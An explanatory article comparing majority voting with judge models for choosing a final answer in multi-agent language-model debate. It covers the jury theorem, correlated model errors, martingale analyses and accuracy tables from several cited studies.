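# Judge Models That Read Debating Agents' Reasoning, Compared with Majority Voting

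## Votes, judges and debating agents: the basic setup

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Most of the research on it dates from 2023 or later. Researchers hope that one model will catch another's mistake. The models do not always agree after debating, so the system needs a way to choose a final answer. A majority vote picks the most common answer. Alternatively, a judge, which can be another model or a person, reads the reasoning and decides which answer is correct, even if only one of the models gave it.

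### A price that rises and falls

A small problem is enough to show how the two procedures differ. A price of 200 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the task is to find the final price. The rise adds 20% of 200, which is 40, making the price 240. The fall subtracts 20% of 240, which is 48, leaving 192. In general, a rise and then a fall of the same percentage *p* (as a fraction) multiply the price by (1 + *p*)(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*², here 0.96, so the price always ends below where it began. It is easy to take both percentages of the original 200 by mistake, which makes the changes seem to cancel.

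Suppose three models answer. Two answer 200 and write that the changes cancel. The third answers 192 and writes that the cut is 20% of 240.

Each of the three is an *agent*, which is a language model, or one run of it, that answers the question and gives its reasoning. The agents can all be the same model, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and can produce different solutions to the same question on different runs. An agent's *final answer is* the number it ends on, without the working. In each *round*, every agent writes once, and the *transcript* is everything the agents wrote, round by round. The price question is a *split case* because the agents' final answers differ.

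An *aggregation rule* turns the agents' outputs into one answer. Call the agents' reasoning *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and their final answers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃. A majority vote uses only the *a*'s and returns the most common value. Strictly speaking, this is a plurality vote, since two agents out of five are enough if the other three all give different answers. On the price question it returns 200, which is wrong, and it would do so whether the two agents who gave that answer had argued well, badly or not at all.

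A judge reads the question and each agent's reasoning *r* and answer *a*. The solutions here differ in the amount they use to calculate the second 20%. A judge that checks this step finds that the amount is 240 and returns 192. Replacing the majority's answer with the minority's is called a *flip*, and this flip is correct.

However, the judge might not make the check. A judge that made the same mistake as the two agents would return 200. So would a judge that relied mainly on the agents' agreement, and it would be slower and use more computation than a vote. A judge can also overturn a correct majority. If two agents had answered 192 and one had argued fluently that the changes cancel, a vote would have given the right answer, but a judge might have been persuaded to choose 200. Whether judges are worth using therefore depends on how often they correct a wrong majority and how often they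 overturn a correct one, which a single example cannot show.

### One debate, step by step

So far each agent has written only once. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, added the rounds of reading and revising, and many later systems follow their procedure. It runs like this:

1. Each agent solves the problem on its own.
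2. A program pastes the other agents' full solutions into each agent's prompt (the text that a model receives as input) and asks for an updated answer, "using the solutions from other agents as additional information".
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority's answer stands.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024) spell out that last step in the conference version of the same paper. There is no separate judge, and each agent weighs the others' reasoning for itself. The final vote counts only the agents' answers, but reasoning can still affect the result by changing those answers before the vote.

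In one worked example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. One agent got 595 at once. The other treated the number of rubies as unknown, tried out values and ended on 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and changed its answer to 560. It reached 595 only in the third round.

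The exchange can also produce an answer that no agent began with. In another example, three agents had to work out 3 + 7×9 + 19 − 21×18, which is −293. Their first answers were 378, −351 and −357. Neither a vote on those answers nor a judge limited to picking one of them could have returned −293. In the next round, two agents wrote −293 and one wrote 19, so the majority vote gave the correct result.

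Discussion can also lead an agent from a right answer to a wrong one. In a third case, very similar to the price problem, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, and a friend says that this overstates the true number by 20%. The true number *x* satisfies 1.2*x* = 48, so it is 40. One agent wrote this. The other took 20% of 48 instead of 20% of the true number, and got 38.4. In the next round, the agent with the right answer called the other solution incorrect, but then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and gave 38.4 itself. By the end, both agents had rounded their answer to 38.

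Du and colleagues describe their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggest that training on human feedback may be the reason. Prompts that encouraged agents to keep their own solutions made them somewhat less agreeable, and led to longer debates and better final answers. They also acknowledge that debates usually converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed. *Free-MAD* (2025) cites later studies that found a similar tendency among agents to favour the majority's answer.

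Once the agents read each other's reasoning, the 240 step may persuade the two agents that answered 200, and then any rule returns 192. The disagreement may also persist, which leaves the choice between vote and judge described above. Or the agent with 192 may switch to 200. All three final answers then match, so a system that calls in a judge only when agents disagree will never call one. A judge that reads the whole transcript would still find the 240 in the first round, but one that receives only the last round might not.

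The 2024 version measures how much the discussion helped on average by comparing the percentages of correct answers from a single agent, a vote on several agents' answers without discussion, and a debate with three agents and two rounds.

| Task | Single agent | Majority vote, no discussion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grade-school word problems | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
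| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |

Debate scores higher than voting in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2023 version reports test sets of one hundred questions each, so the four-point lead over voting on word problems amounts to about four questions, and the margins of error overlap. The lead on arithmetic is larger, but the voting score changed from 69.0 in the 2023 version to 75.0 in the 2024 version, while the debate score stayed the same. The model was a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, far weaker than current ones. The table compares voting before a discussion with settling the answer after one, by agreement or by vote, so it gives no information about judges.

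### Two uses of the word "debate"

In the procedure of Du and colleagues, agents debate so that they can revise their answers and together reach a more accurate one. An older use of the word comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a contest in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and only one can win. The contest is meant to help with *scalable oversight*, meaning methods by which a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable AI system. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers both.

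In the second setting, the price problem goes to two *debaters*, agents that each argue for a position before a judge. One defends 200 and the other defends 192. Neither is supposed to concede, since that means losing. The judge might be unable to work out successive percentages alone but still follow the objection that the cut applies to 240. If so, the judge has supervised debaters that are better at arithmetic than it is. Developers may also use the verdict to train the debaters, so the judge's mistakes can affect much more than this one question.

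The two uses are easy to confuse because they share a name and both have language models exchange arguments about a question over several rounds. The presence of a judge does not distinguish them, since many systems built only to get better answers also end with a judge.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) treats oversight and answer generation as related but distinct purposes of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which is about oversight, puts "debate" in quotation marks when the word refers to methods that rely on discussion and majority voting. A finding that discussion improves a group's answers on school mathematics is not evidence that a weak judge can supervise strong debaters, and failure at one does not imply failure at the other.

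### How common each rule is

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, lists three main ways to get a single answer from a debate: majority voting, a judge, and consensus, which he defines as no agent disagreeing with the proposed solution. He adds that papers do not always distinguish consensus from majority voting. The two are hard to separate in the procedure above, because its agents usually converge and the vote matters only when they don't.

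*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest count. It reviews 141 papers and classifies 151 approaches, because some papers test several designs. Majority vote has a share of 46.4%, and argument evaluation, in which a judge assesses the quality of the arguments, has 13.4%. According to a footnote, these are shares of only the 97 approaches whose papers set out a formal procedure for reaching the result, so they don't show that about one in seven of all the approaches uses a judge. The counts in the table are calculated from these percentages.

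| How the system reaches its result | Share of the 97 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% | 45 |
| Consensus | 20.6% | 20 |
| Argument evaluation by a judge | 13.4% | 13 |
| Scoring of the candidate answers | 10.3% | 10 |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% | 5 |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% | 4 |

Motger and colleagues separately classify all 151 approaches by who makes the final decision. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of them, and a judge decides in 39.1%, or 59 approaches. A further 4.0% combine the two, usually by having the agents try to agree and using a judge if they fail. Judges are therefore about three times as common as one would infer from the 13.4%. One system, in which a committee of judges votes on the verdict, is listed as judge-based in one classification and as a majority vote in the other.

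That leaves 46 judge-based approaches outside the argument-evaluation row. Some use another rule from the table, but many probably belong to the 54 approaches with no formal procedure. If so, a good part of the literature uses a judge without specifying how the judge should decide.

All these shares describe published designs. The survey, whose searches ran in March and July 2025, covered only text-based debates among AI agents and did not measure accuracy or commercial use. A large share is weak evidence that a rule works well, and Motger and colleagues conclude that the field settled on its usual design, including voting, more by convention than by systematic comparison. The task also limits which rule can be used. Collective decisions are most common in mathematics and logic, where two agents can write exactly the same number, while judges are typical in medical diagnosis and the evaluation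 of texts. When Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, they left out the majority-vote baseline because paragraphs that all differ have no majority.

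## When majority voting gives the right answer and when it fails

Whether a majority vote returns the right answer depends on how often the agents are right and how often the wrong ones agree with each other. The usual argument for asking several models instead of one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two possible answers to a question. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. As more voters join, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% if *p* is above 1/2 and falls towards zero if *p* is below 1/2.

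With three voters, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

*P*₃ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). With five such voters the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than asking one of them, and a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

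The number of voters needed depends heavily on how far *p* is from one half. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a majority vote of *N* independent voters with *p* above 1/2 is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − 1/2)²). The bound is very loose for small groups, but it guarantees 99% accuracy with 58 voters at *p* = 0.7 and with 922 voters at *p* = 0.55.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which can help the vote by splitting the wrong votes. Choi and colleagues also show that, with enough independent voters, the right answer wins as long as it is more probable than any single wrong answer, even if fewer than half the voters choose it on average. For example, if five voters are each right 40% of the time and no two wrong votes ever match, the right answer needs only two votes to win, and the group is right 71.5% of the time (breaking ties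 at random). If all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the figure is 31.7% again.

### Many samples from one model

Language models made the theorem easy to apply. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed *self-consistency*, which samples several worked solutions from a single model and returns the answer that most of them reach. This is the vote without discussion from the earlier comparison with debate, with each sample counting as an agent.

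The samples are independent in the sense that the model writes each one without seeing the others. But *p* can vary between questions, so a model that scores 70% on a test need not have a 70% chance on every question. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model has a 90% chance on two thirds of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, which still averages 70%. A vote on three samples scores 72.0%, compared with 78.4% if *p* were 70% on every question, and a vote on five scores 71.5%. As the number of samples grows, the score approaches 66.7%, below that of a single sample, because the vote gets nearly every question in the harder third wrong.

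So self-consistency removes random slips but makes habitual mistakes more likely to be the final answer. If a model usually takes both percentages of 200 in the price problem, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer, 200.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Using different models would fix this if they had different habits. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several models tend to make on the same questions, and a small change to the jury calculation shows what they cost. Suppose that with probability *c* all three voters copy a single draw, and that otherwise they vote independently. The majority's accuracy is then

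0.7*c* + 0.784(1 − *c*)

At *c* = 0.5, accuracy is 74.2%, so half of the gain from voting is lost. Adding voters helps little. Even with an unlimited number, accuracy at *c* = 0.5 cannot exceed 85%, because half the time the whole group is still equivalent to one voter.

Real models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. They used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42.3% of the time,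 compared with 12.7% for random picks.

Shared origins explain some of this agreement. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built on the other's language model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more than others. Yet a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for company, architecture and size, so the strongest candidates for a panel of models are also the most likely to fail together.

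None of these percentages can be used as *c*, because they cover only questions that both models missed and don't measure how often that happens. Part of the agreement may also come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those cases the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, though, and most of the 160 questions had a sound key.

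On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Unequal ability could also produce a shortfall. The jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally good. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, all independently, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Anyone who knows which model is best may get more accurate answers by using it alone.

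### How debate can lock in a shared mistake

Discussion might be expected to expose a mistake that a plain vote would pass over. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a mathematical account of why it can do the opposite. They suppose that a model reads a question and the other agents' responses, infers an underlying idea or *concept* θ, and writes its answer from that. In the price problem, one concept is "both percentages apply to 200" and another is "the second percentage applies to 240". The weight that a model gives to a concept after reading *n* responses *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ is proportional to

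(weight from the question alone) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ)

Each response therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the concept that makes it more likely. Suppose an agent starts by favouring the correct concept by 3 to 1, and a solution in which the changes cancel is twice as probable under the wrong concept as under the correct one. After the agent reads two such solutions, the odds are 3 to 4 and the wrong concept is ahead. After five, they are 3 to 32. The fifth solution doubles the odds of the wrong concept even if it repeats the first almost word for word, because the formula treats every response as new evidence.

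Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine the agent's next answer, regardless of the question or the dissenting responses. They call this the "tyranny of the majority". If all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the leading concept goes to zero as more copies join. They also define a *misconception* as a wrong concept that the model scores as a better fit than the true one on more than half of the questions drawn from the true one. They prove that the group's average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception.

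The first two theorems concern very large numbers of agents, while most experiments use three to five. The theorems also assume that once a model has settled on a concept, nothing else in the question or the responses affects what it writes. A model that noticed a particular wrong multiplication in another agent's solution would violate this assumption. Still, the predicted failure does seem to occur in practice. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a systematic weakness in debate, which tends to amplify a wrong answer when most agents start out agreeing on it. The agents already lean towards the mistake, and reading one another's responses pushes them further.

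Estornell and Liu's remedies include showing the agents only the most varied responses from the previous round and having a model look for misconceptions and refute them. They report better results on four benchmarks.

### Debate as a process that leaves accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues claim more broadly that debate does not change the agents' accuracy on average, and that voting accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate. They support this with a mathematical argument and experiments.

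In the mathematical part, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The list is like an urn of coloured balls, with a colour for each answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that colour's share of the balls. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws its answer from those. Each answer's overall probability is still its colour's share.) In every round, each agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each one.

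If three identical agents each start with an urn of 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, each agent is right with probability 0.7. After one round, each urn holds 13 balls.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New chance that an agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 10/13 = 76.9% |
| 2 | 0.441 | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 1 | 0.189 | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 0 | 0.027 | 7/13 = 53.8% |

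Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 9.1/13, or exactly 0.7. The agents were right 70% of the time, so on average 70% of the new balls are for the right answer, and adding them to an urn with the same proportion leaves that proportion unchanged. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. The proportion can rise or fall in a single debate, but its average across debates stays the same.

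In this example, a vote after the debate is very slightly less accurate than a vote before it, at 78.0% against 78.4%. All three agents have added the same balls to their urns, so they now tend to be right or wrong together, and voting therefore improves accuracy less.

The result depends on a symmetry condition, which requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. Agents arranged in a line, where each reads only its neighbours, may not, because they see different evidence and their beliefs diverge.

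A bigger limitation here is that agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments. A flawless derivation and a careless guess each add one ball, so it is hardly surprising that this kind of debate has no tendency to move agents towards the truth. The theorem shows what would follow if language models treated one another's solutions as bare votes, but only experiments can show how closely they do. In the example from Du and colleagues, the two agents that switched to −293, an answer nobody had proposed, can't have been counting votes.

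The experiments used five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with nine kinds of debate, each of which also ended in a vote. The debates differed in which copies read which others' responses and in the number of rounds. The seven tasks were arithmetic, school word problems, medical and logic exams, two tests of common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. The table below gives average accuracy in per cent, using the best of the nine debates for each model. The columns that exclude arithmetic are calculated from the published scores.

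| | Qwen, all seven tasks | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all seven tasks | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

Across the seven tasks combined, majority voting beats every form of debate with both models, and it costs much less to run. But with Qwen, voting's whole lead comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and the form of debate with the best overall score got 76%. Without those questions, the two methods are about equal. The result for Llama is more robust. In tests on a larger Qwen model and GPT-4, the two methods also scored within about a point of each other on most tasks, though some debate designs did much worse. It is safer to conclude from these results that debate rarely improves on voting than that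 voting is better.

The evidence for the martingale is mixed. Choi and colleagues tracked the five agents' average accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. That is true on several tasks, but on the logic exam Qwen's average fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5, which looks like steady harm. In the paper's numbering, round 1 comes after the agents have already read one another's responses once. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4%, but the average in round 1 was 54.0%, so the largest change may have happened before the tracked rounds begin.

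Du and colleagues may have found the opposite because of how their scoring program picked the final answer out of the text of each solution. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and on the word problems Qwen's vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With Du and colleagues' older method, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Choi and colleagues suspect that some of the reported gains from debate came from correct answers that the program had failed to read.

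### What changes if confidence or variety is added

In the urn model, anything that makes right answers count for more than wrong ones will break the balance, which suggests a way to improve debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the urn model with a result from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues use the same kind of concept model as Estornell and Liu, and prove that debate can beat a vote if at least one agent begins with a response that fits the true concept better than any other.

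The earlier odds show how the two results are compatible. Two "changes cancel" solutions had turned odds of 3 to 1 for the correct concept into 3 to 4. Suppose the third agent's solution, which explicitly calculates 20% of 240, is five times as probable under the correct concept as under the wrong one. The odds become 15 to 4, and the correct minority wins. With four wrong solutions instead of two, the odds would be 15 to 16, and the minority would lose. Whether a correct minority wins a debate depends on how much more convincing its reasoning is and how many agents it has to convince.

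*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) responds directly to Choi and colleagues with two changes to the debate procedure. First, the model produces ten answers, and a program keeps five that include as many different ones as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it doesn't change the later rounds. Second, each agent attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and the others give more weight to confident answers.

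In the urn picture, each answer now adds a ball whose size depends on confidence. If right answers in the example have a fixed average weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, a simplification, the expected chance of being right after one round is 72.0% instead of 70%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises whenever confidence correlates positively with correctness, which makes the process a *submartingale*.

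They tested both changes on the same two small models. The table shows percentage accuracy on school word problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they kept out of training.

| | Qwen, word problems | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, word problems | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 31.6 |
| Varied start | 92.0 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 32.1 |
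| Varied start, trained to pick the best answer | 89.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 35.0 |
| Varied start and confidence | 93.2 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 35.2 |

With both changes, debate beats the vote in all four columns, so Choi and colleagues' finding does not hold for all debate. It is less clear that variety and confidence caused the improvement. The varied start draws ten samples, while the vote used five. On the MMLU exam questions, the varied start by itself scored lower than the vote (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen). Variety in the first answers also barely predicted how much an ordinary debate would gain, with correlations of 0.070 and 0.019, the larger of which accounts for about half a per cent of the variation.

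The confidence version received extra training that the models in the vote did not. The fourth row of the table is the most useful check on the effect of that training, because Zhu and colleagues trained those agents to choose the best answer from the group without rewarding accurate confidence. For Llama, these agents did as well as the confidence version. Most of the benefit, at least for Llama, therefore seems to come from learning to evaluate other agents' answers, which is close to what a judge does.

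Confidence scores are also only as reliable as the models' ability to recognize their own mistakes. Before training, Qwen's stated confidence was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points on a set of hard questions, and training reduced this to 15.3. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that filtering responses by confidence may make agents follow one another even more, because the confidence measures are unreliable. The worst case is a shared misconception. If all the agents that take 20% of 200 are confident, weighting by confidence strengthens the wrong majority.

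### What a vote cannot do

Majority voting counts only final answers, so a correct minority loses just as a mistaken one does. Weighting the votes by each agent's past record helps if the dissenter has a better record, but an agent's vote still gets the same weight whether its solution is good or bad.

Debate could beat voting by a wide margin if agents never abandoned a right answer. Choi and colleagues tested a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it, and Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. This version is impossible in practice because the program needs the answer key to know when to protect an answer. When they used the majority's answer in place of the key, having agents keep it or sometimes adopt it, the average was about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but still below the vote.

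In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, about 14 points above the majority vote. That figure overstates the group's ability, since some lone right answers are luck. Fifteen models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. A judge that read the reasoning could recover only the cases where it could recognise the reasons for the right answer as better, and the number of such cases has to be measured. *Group Perspective Matters* calls it fundamentally infeasible to evaluate an agent's reasoning during a debate without knowing the correct answer, which is too strong for the price problem, where anyone can see that the cut applies to 240 without being told that the answer is 192. The claim is more plausible for a question of fact, where a false statement and a true one may look equally well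 supported.

Majority voting also needs answers that match, and the biographies in Du and colleagues' experiments did not. Choi and colleagues also had no vote to compare with debate when they extended their experiments to summaries of news articles. They reported the best agent's score in each round, which hardly changed. They suggest grouping answers by meaning and counting the answers in each group. This may be enough for short factual answers, but grouping longer texts requires deciding which differences matter, because two summaries can agree in nearly every sentence while one gets the central fact wrong.

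## How a judge agent turns a debate into a verdict

A judge can choose between texts that a program can't count as votes, such as translations. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) used a judge for translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences, including a military phrase that literally means "eat up an enemy division". It also used a judge for arithmetic puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong.

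In one debate design, an affirmative debater gives an answer, and a negative debater is instructed to disagree and offer its own. At the end of each round, the judge reads the whole debate so far and decides whether it has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate stops. If the debate reaches its round limit first, the judge extracts a final answer from the full history.

In one puzzle, a circle rolls around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the task is to count the turns the small circle makes before it returns to its starting point. Dividing the large circumference by the small one gives 3, and a model that reviewed its own work kept that answer. In the debate, the negative side pointed out that going around the large circle adds one turn, and the judge accepted 4.

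On 200 puzzles of this sort, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote over several samples, and 37.0% with debate and a judge. The 15-question lead over voting can't all be credited to the judge, because the debate may also have produced better answers to choose from. On the translations, the debaters' quality mattered more than the judge's. Human raters gave an average of 3.69 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 debated and judged, 3.47 when the weaker Vicuna-13B judged instead, and 3.25 when Vicuna-13B debated and GPT-3.5 judged.

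Stopping a debate early saves computation, and Liang and colleagues found that debates needed early stopping to do well. But a judge that stops early may accept a wrong answer before anyone has made the decisive objection. The judge also can't treat continued disagreement as a sign of doubt, since the negative debater has to disagree even when the first answer is right.

### What the judge reads

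Giving the judge the whole transcript is safest if an agent might have abandoned a right answer, as in the price problem. But a longer transcript is not always more useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. Removing the rebuttals that followed the opening statements made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy.

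*MADRAG* (2026) is an essay-scoring system whose judge reads an advocate's case for an essay and a skeptic's reply. Adding a second round of debate made the scores much less accurate, as did joining the two sides' full threads. The paper suggests that longer debates drift off topic and contain contradictions between distant passages, which makes them harder to weigh.

A weaker judge may need the extra rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using the verdicts of a deliberately weakened judge. Those verdicts stayed most reliable when the judge read an opening, a reply and a rebuttal, and least reliable when it read only the opening. With the rebuttal, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without a rebuttal. This does not necessarily contradict the result on opening statements, which concerns single verdicts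 rather than a judge's performance during training.

A summary is shorter still. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a model that summarises earlier rounds for the debating agents and highlights where they agree and disagree. Giving a judge such a summary would be risky because it might leave out the one line that matters, such as "20% of 240". If it reported that most agents answered 200, the judge could also end up just counting votes again.

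Designers may hide some of the debaters' text from the judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater reasons privately and then writes an argument, and the judge sees only the argument. This gives the judge less to read, but it also hides any doubts the debater expressed in private.

Names and vote counts can sway a judge even though they don't show whether the reasoning is sound. Liang and colleagues found that their judge favoured the debater that ran on the same model as itself. Removing names may not fix this, since the judge could be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Vote counts are more relevant than names, because agreement is real evidence when the agents' errors are independent. Deleting the line that reports the count doesn't hide it, because a judge that reads three solutions can count how many agree.

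The order of the arguments can also affect the verdict. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) has the judge read each pair of arguments in both orders and averages the scores. This doubles the number of judgments but stops either side from gaining an advantage just by going first.

### Comparing, checking and solving

After reading the text, a judge can compare the candidate answers, check their steps, or solve the problem independently and see which candidate matches. Liang and colleagues' example judge prompt contains only an instruction to evaluate both sides' answers and decide which is correct, without specifying a method.

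Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, give their judge a more specific task. Two agents separately search for evidence and reason about it, without debating. The judge receives both agents' answers along with their reasoning, searches and retrieved text. It checks whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, then chooses the better-supported answer. If neither answer is adequate, the judge writes its own.

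In one example, two agents debate whether two people are both television writers. The first agent says yes because one of the people had worked in television production. The second says no because the retrieved text describes only the other person as a writer. Checking both answers against the text shows that the first agent assumed the production work made that person a writer, and the judge chose "no". A judge that compared the answers only for fluency could have chosen either.

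Wu and Cardie also counted how often the judge, running on GPT-4o-mini, reached the right answer in different situations. FEVER tests fact-checking, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several pieces of information.

| The two agents' answers | FEVER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 80 of 95 (84.2%) | 48 of 53 (90.6%) |
| Different wrong answers, or both empty | 5 of 34 (14.7%) | 10 of 143 (7.0%) |
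| The same wrong answer | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 0 of 115 (0.0%) |

The judge was good at choosing between a right and a wrong answer, where random guessing would succeed half the time. But it almost never corrected a mistake that both agents made, so it didn't solve the problem of correlated errors. The judge may have shared the agents' misconception, since they all ran on the same model, or it may have taken their agreement as proof. The table is consistent with either explanation.

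The table also does not show how the judge would treat a minority, since two agents that disagree have no majority to overturn. Wu and Cardie did compare the full system with a vote among three searching agents. The full system scored 3.6 points higher on HotpotQA, 8.2 on FEVER and 5.4 on MuSiQue, a harder test of combining evidence.

Solving the problem afresh protects the judge from a persuasive wrong argument, at least if it does so before reading the debate. But it also makes the judge much like one more agent with a deciding vote. On a question the judge can't answer, relying on its own solution loses the help that the other agents' reasoning was supposed to provide.

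### What the judge may return

The simplest output is a choice among the candidates. This choice is easy to trace to a particular argument, but it can't be right if all the candidates are wrong, as in the earlier −293 example. A judge that is allowed to write a new answer can still be right in such cases. In *Reasoning Court*, though, the judge reached the correct answer this way in only 15 of the 177 cases in which both agents failed without giving the same wrong answer. Such a judge can also replace a correct answer with a mistake of its own.

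A judge can also attach a confidence to its verdict so that a person can review the doubtful cases. This helps only if more confident verdicts are more often correct. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model estimate the probability that its own answers were true. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates was right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. By contrast, the quarter with the most agreement across repeated samples was right about 59% of the time. Larger models may estimate their own accuracy better.

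Finally, a judge can make no choice. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) take this approach in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*. Their adjudicator rules on each challenge and rebuttal separately, but makes no arguments and holds no belief of its own. It also has no access to the debaters' personas, the philosophical outlooks they argue from, so that its rulings depend on the arguments and not on who made them.

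The adjudicator gives each side a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics. The system combines them using weights *w* and 1 − *w*:

score = *w* × logic + (1 − *w*) × ethics

If the challenger outscores the defender by at least a threshold τ, the critique is valid. If the defender leads by at least τ, the rebuttal is valid. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7, and τ is 0.2. The challenger wins by 0.3 if all the weight is on logic and loses by 0.3 if it is all on ethics. With equal weights, both score 0.6 and the exchange is unresolved.

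A valid critique forces the defender to weaken part of its position, while an unresolved exchange is only recorded as an uncertainty. Raising τ therefore reduces the number of changes forced on the basis of a narrow lead, but leaves more questions open.

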